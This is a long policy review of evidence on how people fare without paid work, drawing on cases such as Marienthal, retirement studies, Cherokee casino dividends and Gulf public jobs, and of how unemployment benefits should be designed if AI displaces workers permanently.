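The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought the distress of unemployment came mainly from losing things other than pay, such as a timetable, social contact, status and a shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer blamed the lack of money, which leaves people unable to plan their lives. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of how people without ordinary jobs fare, Chan, Bales and two other Google DeepMind researchers conclude that both were partly right. In an Australian study they cite, financial strain was the best predictor of how unemployed people felt, but status, time structure and shared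 purpose also mattered.

Several cases help to separate the three losses, because they did not all change together.

| Case | Income | Daily structure | Social standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Austrian factory town loses its factory, about 1930 | Falls sharply | Lost | Falls |
| Long-term unemployed people in the same town get guaranteed jobs, 2020 | Rises | Partly restored | Rises |
| Long-term unemployed Germans retire | Changes little | Changes little | Rises |
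| Cherokee families receive casino dividends | Rises | Changes little | Changes little |
| Gulf citizens hold government jobs | High | Light duties | High |

### Marienthal in the 1930s

Marienthal, near Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed during the Great Depression. Researchers from Vienna studied the town from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected three-quarters of the families and about half of the workers, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. They kept records on 478 families, took 62 life histories, and collected time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020). Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel published the results in 1933.

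The townspeople had plenty of free time but did less with it. Oeser writes in an account of the findings that they read few books and newspapers, came late even to meals and stopped planning ahead. Political and debating clubs disappeared. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch. The researchers classified families as unbroken, resigned or broken down.

Poverty could explain much of this. Benefits were small and could run out, and people's health suffered. The book also reports that the unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult, while the most apathetic families averaged 19. That pattern fits Fryer's explanation at least as well as Jahoda's.

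Marienthal resembled an automated economy in that a large part of the community lost its work at once. Having so many unemployed neighbours did not prevent the apathy. But Marienthal was destitute, while a country in which machines did most of the work could be rich, so the study provides little evidence about life on a generous and secure income.

### Guaranteed jobs in the same town

Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the scheme, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Most participants worked for a new social enterprise, where they gardened, renovated furniture, looked after children or helped elderly residents. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation.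 Anyone could refuse the job and keep their unemployment benefit, but nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training refused it.

Kasy and Lehner grouped the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start work four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared those who had started work with those still waiting. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

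| Outcome | In the programme's jobs | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | +0.20 |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | +0.15 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | +0.11 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | +0.05, possibly chance |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | +0.05, possibly chance |

Average income also rose, from 888 to 1,280 euros a month. No group received the extra 392 euros without a job, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of work from the effect of money. Only about 43 people answered most of the survey questions.

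A second comparison, with long-term unemployed people in nearby towns, suggests that participants' gains did not come mainly from higher income, because the gains lasted when the income gap shrank. In early 2021 the participants already in jobs had almost 400 euros a month more than the people in those towns. A year later, when both groups of participants had been through the programme, the gap was only about 136 euros. Yet their lead on an index of what work provides, including structure, contact and recognition as well as freedom from financial strain, was about 0.12 in the first year and 0.13 in the second. Participants did still feel more secure about money, which a reliable transfer might also achieve. Only about 30 percent of the people in the other towns answered the second survey.

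People who had just begun training and were still waiting for their jobs rated their social status higher than the long-term unemployed in the other towns did. Expecting a job seems to have improved how they saw their own position.

The evidence on cash is harder to apply to people without work. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by Kasy and Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, reports that the German basic income trial improved recipients' mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and that much of the gain outlasted the payments. But none of those recipients was unemployed at the start. They received cash in addition to the structure and standing of a job, while a displaced worker would receive it after losing both. In the American OpenResearch trial, well-being improved only in the first year.

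Kasy and Lehner conclude that guaranteed jobs may do more for the long-term unemployed, while basic income may do more for people who already have a place in working life. That is plausible, but the guaranteed jobs they studied let a few dozen people rejoin a society in which nearly everyone else worked. In an economy with little demand for labour, people might not need a job as much to feel included.

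### Becoming happier by retiring

When long-term unemployed people retire, their daily lives change little, but others no longer expect them to look for work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used this change in expectations to isolate the effect of social standing.

They describe well-being as having two parts. One comes from income and leisure, and the other, which they call identity utility, comes from living up to what society expects of one's group. If I stands for that second part, their assumption is:

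I(working age, no job) < I(working age, job) = I(retirement age, no job)

Unemployed people should therefore become more satisfied when they retire, while employed people's satisfaction should on average stay about the same.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2011, Hetschko and colleagues used a German survey of the same people every year. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average satisfaction of 696 long-term unemployed people rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, it stayed at about 7.2. After allowing for changes in health, income and family life, men who retired from long-term unemployment gained about 0.4 points more than men who retired from work. By comparison, getting married raises satisfaction by about 0.2 points, according to the economists' summary for VoxEU. Women gained little unless they had also been unemployed earlier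 in life.

Retirement changes some things besides the norm. Pensioners no longer have to apply for jobs, and those who had been searching gained more. A pension is also more secure than an unemployment benefit, which may stop. Some of the improvement could come from moving to lasting support without conditions. That would be encouraging for a permanent transfer, but it would not show that norms caused the harm.

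Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022), in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, come closer to isolating the effect of the norm that people should work. They followed men in ten European countries who had little or no paid work and received neither a pension nor disability insurance. When these men passed the age at which their country first allowed people to claim a pension, their own position did not change, but more of their contemporaries began to retire. The share of the men with signs of depression then fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The researchers found no such effect among women, employed men or disabled men, and their tests did not support income security or shared leisure as the explanation.

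The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?*, a summary by Wachtel from the University of Southern California, reports that depression fell by 18 points after one year and 37 after five. In the uncorrected data, the rate of depression among unemployed men differs by only about 20 points between ages 50 and 70. For the effect to be 37 points, depression would otherwise have had to become much more common as the men aged.

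The norm seems to affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel from hour to hour. Research that Hetschko and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed Germans were sadder than employed people during similar activities, but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Over a whole day, the two groups felt about equally good. These findings are less bleak than those from Marienthal, perhaps because modern German benefits prevent the worst poverty.

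Retirement may not remove all the harm of unemployment. Hetschko and colleagues found that when unemployed people retired, their satisfaction returned to the level they had reported before losing their jobs. But *I Can't Forget about U* (2024), which uses data from several European countries, finds that retired people who were unemployed during their working lives still have lower well-being.

Retirees are the best available example of a large group living on transfers without shame. But most people think retirees have earned their pensions. The Germans who retired early because of unemployment generally needed at least 15 years of insurance to qualify. A 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed would have no such record, and nobody knows whether others would see that person's transfer as earned.

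### Casino dividends among the Eastern Cherokee

In the late 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began paying every member an equal share of its casino profits, with no work conditions. Adults received roughly 4,000 dollars a year. Researchers were already following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them Native American, so they could compare families before and after the payments began, and compare recipients with neighbours who received nothing.

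In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), Randall Akee and colleagues found that in the poorest households, an extra 4,000 dollars a year gave children about one more year of schooling by age 21 and made them 22 percent less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents did not work measurably less. Jane Costello and colleagues (2003) found that behavioural problems declined among children whose families rose out of poverty, apparently because parents supervised them more closely. Anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

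These results are evidence against the fear that lasting unearned income must harm the next generation. The dividend also resembles a payment from a public wealth fund. But it was too small to replace a wage, and the casino brought jobs to the area as well as money. The children usually had working parents, so the results do not show how children would fare if their parents had no prospect of a job.

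### Government jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf states share much of their oil and gas wealth with citizens through government jobs and subsidies. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 percent. Across Arab countries, public-sector employees report being happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. Public-sector jobs are more secure, pay better and are often less demanding.

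Many young citizens have preferred to wait for a government job rather than take a private one. This resembles dependence in the strict sense because a generous state offer keeps people from accepting available work, although they are waiting for a job, not a benefit. After oil prices fell in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private employment, but many expected higher pay than private firms offered. When people objected to subsidy cuts, the authorities often responded with repression. That fits Drago and Laine's warning about states that no longer need their citizens' work.

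Of these cases, the Gulf is the most like an automated economy in how it gets its wealth. Oil brings in money with little labour from citizens, and foreign workers do much of the private sector's work, as machines might elsewhere. But citizens have mostly received their share as salaries for jobs with a title and a workplace. Their satisfaction suggests that people can live well doing light work of limited economic value, but it is weak evidence of how they would fare without a job.

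### Preserving paid work or waiting for norms to change

People's choices and stated preferences favour keeping paid work. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working, though many worked less. Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, asked 1,215 unemployed Austrians about a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income that would pay the same amount. On average, 84 percent supported the job and 62 percent the income, and most supported both. Part of the gap may have arisen because the guaranteed income would have replaced existing benefits, while the job would have been added to them.

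These people all lived in societies where most adults worked, so their preferences partly reflect that norm. Chan and colleagues cite British research in which unemployment hurt people less when their partner, others in their household or many people in their region were also out of work. If few people had jobs, being without one might no longer seem like a personal failure.

Living among other unemployed people may ease the shame of being out of work without protecting people's health. A Danish study of plant closures found that displaced workers were 79 percent more likely to die in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11 percent more likely 20 years later. Chan and colleagues note that this effect was stronger where local unemployment was high.

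The norm might also change too slowly to help the first people AI displaces. If Goldman Sachs's forecast is right, most adults will still be working in ten years and will probably still expect others to work. Weakening the norm early could do harm, because in Lindbeck's theory stigma brings some people back to work when jobs return.

Chan and colleagues call a UBI "highly insufficient" for well-being because it replaces only income. Their review leaves out basic income trials, so they base this conclusion on evidence about other groups. Their evidence on retired people is more hopeful. Most people keep about the same level of well-being when they retire, and an hour or two of volunteering a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose. The 20 to 30 percent who feel forced to retire do worse, and retirement also seems to speed up the decline of memory and reasoning.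 People on a lasting transfer might therefore need something to do, but not necessarily for 40 hours a week, and whether they had chosen to stop working would matter a great deal.

The qualities that made paid work valuable may also be hard to preserve. The participants in Marienthal did things their neighbours needed and gained recognition. If everyone knew that a machine could do the same work better for almost nothing, a guaranteed job would still fill the day but might bring less respect, though no trial has tested this.

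## How the best benefit changes when the job is not coming back

Economic models generally favour higher benefits when jobs are scarce. For people whose skills have lost most of their value, the models generally favour lasting support with no requirement to look for work. In these models, a benefit protects people from having to cut their spending suddenly but can also keep them out of work longer, and both effects change when the loss of work is permanent.

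### The Baily-Chetty rule

The standard rule for unemployment benefits, which the economist Martin Baily derived in 1978, is to keep raising the benefit while the value of steadier spending exceeds the cost of longer unemployment. Raj Chetty later showed, in *A General Formula for the Optimal Level of Social Insurance*, that a version of this rule holds in a very wide class of models.

Suppose 95 of every 100 people work and pay a tax, and the other five are unemployed and each receive $400 a week. The government is considering adding $4 to that.

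Unemployed people spend less than workers, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. How much more depends on how far their spending has fallen and on their risk aversion, which measures how quickly money gains value as people become poorer. If risk aversion is 2 and spending falls by 15 percent, a dollar is worth about 30 percent more to an unemployed person than to a worker (2 × 0.15 = 0.30).

The cost of raising the benefit depends on the elasticity of unemployment, which is the percentage rise in time out of work for each 1 percent rise in the benefit. A raise of 4 dollars is 1 percent, so with an elasticity of 0.5, the number of unemployed people goes up by half a percent, from 5 to 5.025. The raise itself costs 20 dollars a week, the extra claims cost about 10 dollars, and the state loses about 50 cents in tax. The benefit is already too high, because workers pay about 1.53 dollars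 for every dollar of the raise and that dollar is worth only 1.30 dollars to the person who gets it.

This calculation counts only what others pay when people stay unemployed slightly longer. It leaves out any loss to the unemployed themselves because they chose to search a little less, so the time they gain is worth about as much to them as the chance of a job they give up.

Kroft and Notowidigdo (2010), in *Should Unemployment Insurance Vary With the Unemployment Rate?*, give a simplified formula that amounts to raising the benefit if

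γ × (Δc/c) > ε / (1 − u)

where γ is risk aversion, Δc/c is the fall in spending, ε is the elasticity and u is the unemployment rate. The same fall in spending can justify opposite decisions:

| | Jobs are plentiful | Jobs are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from steadier spending | 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 | 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Elasticity | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of longer unemployment | 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53 | 0.1 / 0.90 = 0.11 |
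| The benefit is | Too high | Too low |

Fifteen percent is a larger fall in consumption than researchers have usually found. Gruber (1994), in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, estimated that consumption fell by an average of 7 percent among unemployed Americans and would have fallen more than three times as much without insurance. At 7 percent, the gain in the example is only 0.14, barely more than the cost when jobs are scarce. Gruber concluded that American benefit levels were justified only if people were fairly risk-averse.

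### Applying the rule to a permanent loss

Economists designed the rule for people between jobs. In *Optimal Provision of Social Insurance Benefits*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Finkelstein (2022) describes unemployment insurance as covering lost spending while someone is temporarily out of work, and assigns permanently displaced workers to programmes such as disability insurance. The same reasoning can still show how a lasting loss would change the best benefit.

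A permanent loss usually means a larger fall in spending, but each percentage point may hurt less. Chetty and Adam Szeidl (2007) attributed this to commitments such as a mortgage. A household that spends half its income on housing and half on food can absorb a temporary 10 percent cut in income without moving, but only by cutting food by 20 percent. If the loss is permanent, the household will eventually move somewhere cheaper and spread the cut more evenly. Risk aversion could be as high as 4 for an ordinary spell of unemployment and closer to 1 for a large permanent loss. Multiplying the fall in spending by risk aversion gives 0.40 for both a 10 percent fall at a risk aversion of 4 and a 40 percent fall at a risk aversion of 1. This shortcut is inaccurate for falls as large as 40 percent, for which the exact figure is 0.67 under the usual assumptions. People with permanent losses would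 then have the stronger claim, though by less than the size of their loss suggests.

If jobs are lost permanently across the whole economy, the cost side changes too. In the extreme case, nobody without a job could find one, so the elasticity would be zero. Under the rule, the state would then raise the benefit until people with and without jobs spent the same amount.

Paying for the benefit would be much harder if unemployment were high. Giving each unemployed person a dollar costs each worker about 5 cents when 5 percent of people are unemployed, and 67 cents when 40 percent are. A tax on wages could not support a generous benefit for long at the higher rate, so the money would have to come from the owners of the machines.

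### Queues for jobs

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and employers have 20 jobs to fill. If one person receives a higher benefit, searches less and misses a job she would otherwise have got, somebody else takes it. She is unemployed for longer, but 80 people are still out of work. Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2016), in *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, call this competition for jobs a rat race. When employers offer a limited number of jobs, a higher benefit can have a large effect on how long an individual recipient is unemployed but a small effect on total unemployment.

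Higher benefits can also lead employers to create fewer jobs, because unemployed people who can hold out for better pay may force them to raise wages. The economy-wide elasticity will be smaller than the individual one only if this effect is weaker than the first.

Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018) applied the theory to the United States in a companion paper. They add a correction to the Baily-Chetty rate:

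best rate = Baily-Chetty rate + (1 − M/m) × E

The rate is the share of the old wage that the benefit replaces. M is the economy-wide elasticity, and m is the individual one. E is society's gain when jobs become easier to find, which is positive in a slump and negative in a boom. If the Baily-Chetty rate were 40 percent, M/m were 0.6 and E were 0.25, the best rate would be 0.40 + (1 − 0.6) × 0.25, or 50 percent.

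That is close to the rate they find best in slumps. In booms, when firms struggle to recruit, they put the best rate as low as 33 percent. For someone who earned 1,000 dollars a week, the benefit would range from 330 to 500 dollars. They count unhappiness as well as lost income, and treat being unemployed as a harm worth 30 percent of what an average wage provides.

How the best benefit rate changes in a slump depends on the ratio of the two elasticities. If they are equal, the rate should stay the same. If the economy-wide elasticity is larger, the rate should be lower.

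A permanent shortage of jobs would seem to justify paying the slump rate permanently. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios for advanced AI, however, wages collapse, so people might find work but be unable to live on it. A benefit that stopped when they took such a job would discourage nearly everyone from taking it, and the cost in the rule would be high again. Paying people whether or not they work would avoid most of that cost, because the state would pay no more when someone stopped working.

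### Do people respond less when jobs are scarce?

Kroft and Notowidigdo compared American states over time. They estimated that the elasticity of unemployment duration with respect to benefits was about 0.6 at the average unemployment rate of 6.2 percent and about 0.3 when the rate was 2.3 points higher, though both estimates are imprecise. The fall in spending after a job loss did not clearly vary with the unemployment rate.

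California's records seem to contradict this. Benefits there rise with past pay up to a maximum, which was 450 dollars a week for most of the period. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2024), in *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefit Generosity and Labor Supply from 2002 to 2020*, compared people whose past pay was just below or just above the level at which benefits reach that maximum. From 2002 to 2019, a higher benefit raised the chance that someone was still claiming after a given number of weeks by about as much in bad years as in good ones. The elasticity of total time on benefits with respect to the benefit amount rose from about 0.5 in expansions to 0.8 in the Great Recession, which began in late 2007, because Congress had extended the maximum duration of benefits and people had more weeks in which to respond.

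Both findings can be right, because Bell and colleagues measured how individuals respond, while a comparison between states also captures some of the effect of other people taking the jobs. When people compete for a limited number of jobs, each person can respond as strongly as ever while total unemployment changes less.

Time on benefits also overstates how much work is lost when benefits rise. Bell and colleagues found that in economic expansions, a higher benefit affected time without a job only 20 to 30 percent as much as time spent claiming, because many people stop claiming without finding work. In the Great Recession, the figure was 70 percent.

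### Benefit extensions in the Great Recession and the pandemic

After 2008 the United States extended unemployment benefits from the usual 26 weeks to as many as 99. It is hard to tell whether the longer benefits raised unemployment, because states with high unemployment got the longest extensions.

*The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) uses errors in official unemployment statistics to estimate the effect of longer benefits. Extensions depended on the unemployment rate estimated at the time, which statisticians later revised. Two states with the same true unemployment could therefore have had benefits of different lengths because of an error. The paper concludes from such cases that the extensions raised national unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

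*Unemployment Benefits and Unemployment in the Great Recession* (Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues, 2013) reached a very different answer by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. The 2019 revision estimates that the benefit extensions raised unemployment in 2011 by 2.15 percentage points, mostly because employers facing higher wages created fewer jobs.

Employers' expectations may explain part of the gap. A firm creating a job considers the wages it will pay for years, so it should react more to a lasting change in benefits than to a temporary one. Hagedorn and colleagues estimate that 20 extra weeks of benefits for one year raise unemployment by 0.54 points, while 10 extra weeks made permanent raise it by 0.86. An extension caused by a statistical error may not have changed anyone's expectations.

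More direct evidence on hiring supports the smaller estimate. Kroft and Notowidigdo cite Ioana Marinescu's study of an online job board, which found no sign that longer benefits led employers to advertise fewer jobs. They also cite an Austrian reform that gave some workers much longer benefits and affected the job search of others who did not qualify. Landais and colleagues read the evidence as showing that uninsured jobseekers do better when benefits for others rise, as expected if jobseekers are queuing for a limited number of jobs. A temporary extension in a slump therefore probably eliminates few jobs. A permanent one could eliminate more, and the American extensions were all temporary.

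During the pandemic, from April to July 2020, the federal government added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, so many people received more than their old job had paid. Bell and colleagues found that people responded much less to benefit levels than they had before the pandemic, and they note that Peter Ganong and colleagues also found little effect on work. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) relies on research by Ganong's team and Chodorow-Reich's team to argue for extending benefits automatically when unemployment is high.

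This experience may not carry over to other slumps, because many workplaces were closed and people feared infection. Scarce jobs may not be the reason for the weak response, since Bell and colleagues found that changes in the economy during the first year did not seem to explain it. Critics such as Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain studied the summer of 2021, when employers were hiring again and about half the states ended the federal programmes early. They found that unemployed people in those states moved into jobs faster, which fits the view that the same benefit does more harm when jobs are available.

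### When to stop requiring a job search

The Baily-Chetty rule sets the size of a benefit but does not specify what the recipient should be required to do. Nicola Pavoni and Gianluca Violante studied that question in *Optimal Welfare-to-Work Programs* (2007), using a model in which people lose skills while out of work.

In an invented example, a month of job search costs 400 dollars, counting the claimant's effort and the official's time checking on it. A newly displaced accounts clerk has a 20 percent chance of finding a job each month, and a job would leave her and the state 20,000 dollars better off in total, so a month of searching has an expected gain of 4,000 dollars. Three years later, her monthly chance is 3 percent and a job would be worth 8,000 dollars, so the expected gain is 240 dollars and requiring her to search loses 160 dollars a month.

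The best programme in the model typically has three stages. It begins with ordinary unemployment insurance, with a benefit that falls over time to encourage people to search for work. Officials then check directly that people are searching. Finally, the state stops requiring people to search and pays them a constant amount for life. Reducing the benefit at that stage would make people poorer to encourage a search that is no longer worthwhile.

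The best programme changes over time because the clerk loses skills. If the clerk's prospects stayed the same, whatever was best in the first month would be best in every later month. In the dependence view, this loss of skills is also how a long stay on benefits becomes a trap. Pavoni and Violante's model supports pressure to find work early on, while skills are fresh, but not indefinitely. For some people, the best policy includes lifelong support without conditions, even when employers are hiring.

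AI could take away the value of a skill much faster than disuse does. A translator whose occupation has disappeared might be close to the last stage on the day she loses her job, unless she can retrain. A younger colleague in the same job might be at the first stage. The two are hard to tell apart, as the German study of closed firms showed. Excusing people from job search too soon would create some of the dependence officials wanted to avoid, while waiting too long would make people apply for jobs they could not get.

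Anthropic argues that as extensions lengthen, benefits should depend less on the old wage and move towards a common floor, since it is hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to what they once earned. A former manager and a former cashier would start with different benefits and end with the same one. The manager's income would fall more, but the gradual change would give her time to reduce commitments such as her mortgage.

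### Special treatment for one generation

Job loss from automation can be permanent for workers who trained for the old jobs even if it is temporary for the economy. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modelled this case with older workers who have already chosen routine occupations and cannot leave them, and younger people who choose an occupation knowing what machines can do.

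The best policy in the model taxes robots while the older group is still working. The tax makes machines more expensive, which supports the pay of people who compete with them but reduces output somewhat. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero, because a tax would then only make production less efficient and encourage young people to train for work that machines do more cheaply.

"Temporary" special treatment could still last 37 years, if the youngest routine workers are 30 and retire at 67. The telephone operators fit the model well, because the lasting losses fell on them and not on the young women who came after. The special treatment can end only if young people have other occupations to enter. If AI could do those too, each new generation would need the same help as the last.

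### Slowing automation down

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) that governments should sometimes slow automation as well as compensate the workers it displaces. These workers need time to move into new work, and many cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide to automate. Slowing automation can therefore be efficient even if the government does not want to redistribute income.

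The argument for slowing automation is strongest when the loss of income is temporary, because being unable to borrow matters most to someone who will later earn enough to repay. A worker who will never recover her old pay needs a transfer, and slowing automation would only postpone that need.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a different reason to expect firms to automate too much. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. The firm that laid them off keeps all of the wage savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

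Suppose a task costs 100 dollars in wages or 30 dollars with AI, so automating it saves 70 dollars. Suppose also that displaced workers get back 30 percent of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and that workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task then costs the industry 35 dollars in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × 100). With seven equal firms, the one that automates loses 5 dollars of that. Automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. With the paper's value for this difficulty, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would make more profit if each stopped at 35 percent.

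| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Share that would maximise their combined profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| UBI | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Wage insurance that raises replaced income from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| A tax of 30 dollars per automated task | 35% | 35% | None |

Of the three policies, only the tax makes firms automate less. A UBI doesn't change the incentive to automate because everyone receives it, with or without a job, so it raises sales by the same amount however many people a firm lays off. Wage insurance goes only to displaced workers, so it replaces some of the spending lost to a layoff. By the model's formulas, firms then automate slightly more, but the gap narrows because each layoff does less damage.

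Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that this does not apply to every kind of UBI, and they think one could still protect living standards alongside the tax. Their model also makes the strong assumption that the owners of firms spend nothing on the industry's products. Korinek and Juelfs's objection to the idea that companies need workers as customers applies here too. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits in the industry, the gap gets smaller. The model measures money, not goods, so it misses what people gain when AI makes products cheaper. It is a reason to prefer wage insurance to a UBI for limiting the side effects of layoffs, but not evidence of how large those effects are.

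### Changing norms and politics

All these models hold people's attitudes to work fixed. If stigma fades as more people claim, as in Lindbeck's theory, an elasticity measured over a few years could be too low for a benefit that lasts decades. Kroft and Notowidigdo also warn that their method suits small changes from present benefits, so it is little help in judging a benefit that replaces a whole wage for life.

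The models also assume a government that raises benefits when they help and lowers them when they don't. Opponents of permanent support expect politicians to find lowering them impossible. The American record is more mixed. Landais and colleagues judge from their model that the long benefits after 2008 were justified and that the government ended them too early, in 2014.

A lifelong payment depends on later governments keeping the promise to pay it. In Pavoni and Violante's model the state always keeps its promise, but officials in Denver broke theirs to make payments for 20 years. A displaced worker who knew that history would have good reason to save some of the money and keep looking for a job, even if the best programme in theory would let her stop looking.

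## What evidence each case requires, and how to tell the cases apart in time

By December 2026 there was some evidence that AI was making it harder for young people to get a first job, but no evidence of a lasting fall in demand for labour across the economy. Such a fall would be hard to recognise early. Americans have twice mistaken temporary unemployment for a permanent change, and Europeans in the 1970s expected a recovery that took decades to arrive. But a government can act without certainty by comparing the harm of ending support too soon with the harm of keeping it too long.

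### What a government needs to know

If job loss is temporary, the main danger is that a benefit delays people's return to work. If demand for labour has fallen permanently across the economy, there are fewer jobs to return to, so it matters more whether the state can pay for support, how recipients and their children live, and whether later governments will keep paying.

| If job loss is | Question | Best evidence so far | Answer |
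|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Do benefits delay the return to work? | Studies of unemployment insurance in American states | Yes, but total unemployment rises less when jobs are scarce |
| Temporary | Do people go back to work when support ends? | OpenResearch, the Seattle and Denver follow-up, Canada's work subsidy | Mostly yes, with a possible loss of earnings decades later |
| Temporary | Do skills and pay decay? | Studies of mass layoffs and of time out of work | Yes, for many workers |
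| Permanent | Can the state fund support? | Economic models | Unknown |
| Permanent | Do recipients live well? | Retired people, Gulf citizens, long-term unemployed people | Partly known, from people in different situations |
| Permanent | Do their children do well? | Cherokee dividends, Mothers' Pensions, Norwegian disability insurance | Unknown for families with no prospect of work |
| Permanent | Will support survive politically? | Alaska's dividend, state pensions | Unknown for a payment that replaces a wage |

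Researchers have answered the questions about temporary loss much better. To measure how pay falls as people spend longer out of work, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2016) used a German rule that let people above certain ages claim unemployment benefits for longer. Those just above an age limit stayed out of work slightly longer than those just below it, and their next jobs paid slightly less. From these differences, Schmieder and colleagues estimated that each extra month without work lowered the next wage by about 0.8 percent, or roughly 9 percent over a year.

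People can leave a benefit without finding work. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic cites research in which household spending dropped sharply when unemployment insurance ran out and other programmes filled only part of the gap. A government that counts only the people leaving its rolls could therefore conclude that they have recovered when they have fallen into poverty.

No trial can directly test the effects of permanent job loss across a society, because participants live among neighbours who still work and pay taxes. Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982, which shows that an unconditional payment can survive many elections. But the dividend is small, and since 2016 state politicians have usually paid less than the original formula would give.

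### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment was about 7 percent in 1961 and still above 5 percent in early 1964, after three years of economic growth. Many people blamed machines. In March 1964 a group including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. *The Triple Revolution* argued that automated production would need fewer and fewer people, and that every family should therefore have a right to an adequate income.

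Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later that year. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4 percent. The commission concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and blamed the earlier unemployment on slow growth in demand. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and the labour force by 1.5 percent, the economy has to grow by about 4.5 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. If it grows by only 3.5 percent, unemployment rises even if the pace of automation has not changed.

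Employers hired millions of people after Congress cut taxes in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War rose soon afterwards. This supported the commission's view, because employers would not have hired those people if machines had already made them unnecessary. The commission still recommended public jobs and a minimum family income, because some workers would lose out even in a growing economy.

### European unemployment in the 1980s

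In the European Community, unemployment rose from about 3 percent in the early 1970s to more than 10 percent in the mid-1980s. Many economists at first blamed the oil shocks and expected the rise to reverse. Oil prices eventually fell, but unemployment stayed high.

Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers (1986) explained this with hysteresis, the idea that a temporary shock can permanently change the level unemployment returns to. Suppose a union bargains for 100 workers, and 10 of them lose their jobs in a recession. The remaining 90 then bargain for the highest wage that keeps all 90 employed. When demand recovers, their pay rises and the other 10 stay out of work. This explanation does not depend on generous benefits.

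*The European Unemployment Dilemma* (1998), by Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent, makes benefits central to its explanation of European unemployment. In an invented example, a laid-off steelworker who earned 1,000 dollars a week can claim 70 percent of that indefinitely. In calm times, another steelworks will pay him 950 dollars, so he takes the job. But if his whole industry is shrinking and his skills are worth only 650 dollars elsewhere, he is better off on the 700-dollar benefit. The longer he stays on it, the more skill he loses. So a benefit that did little harm in the 1960s could keep people out of work for years once economic change became more disruptive.

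This is one of the better arguments for the dependence view, and it applies closely to AI, which could also suddenly reduce the value of a person's skills. A benefit that was lower than the new wage, or that a worker could keep after taking the job, would not hold him back in the same way. Economists still disagree about how much of Europe's unemployment each theory explains.

Some governments made the opposite mistake and treated the shortage of jobs as permanent. In the early 1980s France lowered its pension age from 65 to 60 and cut the standard working week from 40 hours to 39, partly to free jobs for younger people. Unemployment kept rising, and the state was left with decades of extra pension costs. High unemployment also proved temporary in some of Europe, including Germany, where the rate fell from a peak of about 11 percent in 2005 to close to 3 percent by 2019.

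### American unemployment after 2009

US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. By the following summer employers were advertising more jobs, yet the rate was still 9.5 percent. Narayana Kocherlakota, who then headed the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, calculated that, based on past experience, the rate should have been about 6.5 percent with so many vacancies. He concluded that most of the unemployment came from mismatch, meaning people lacked the skills for the available jobs or lived in the wrong places, and that the central bank could do little about it.

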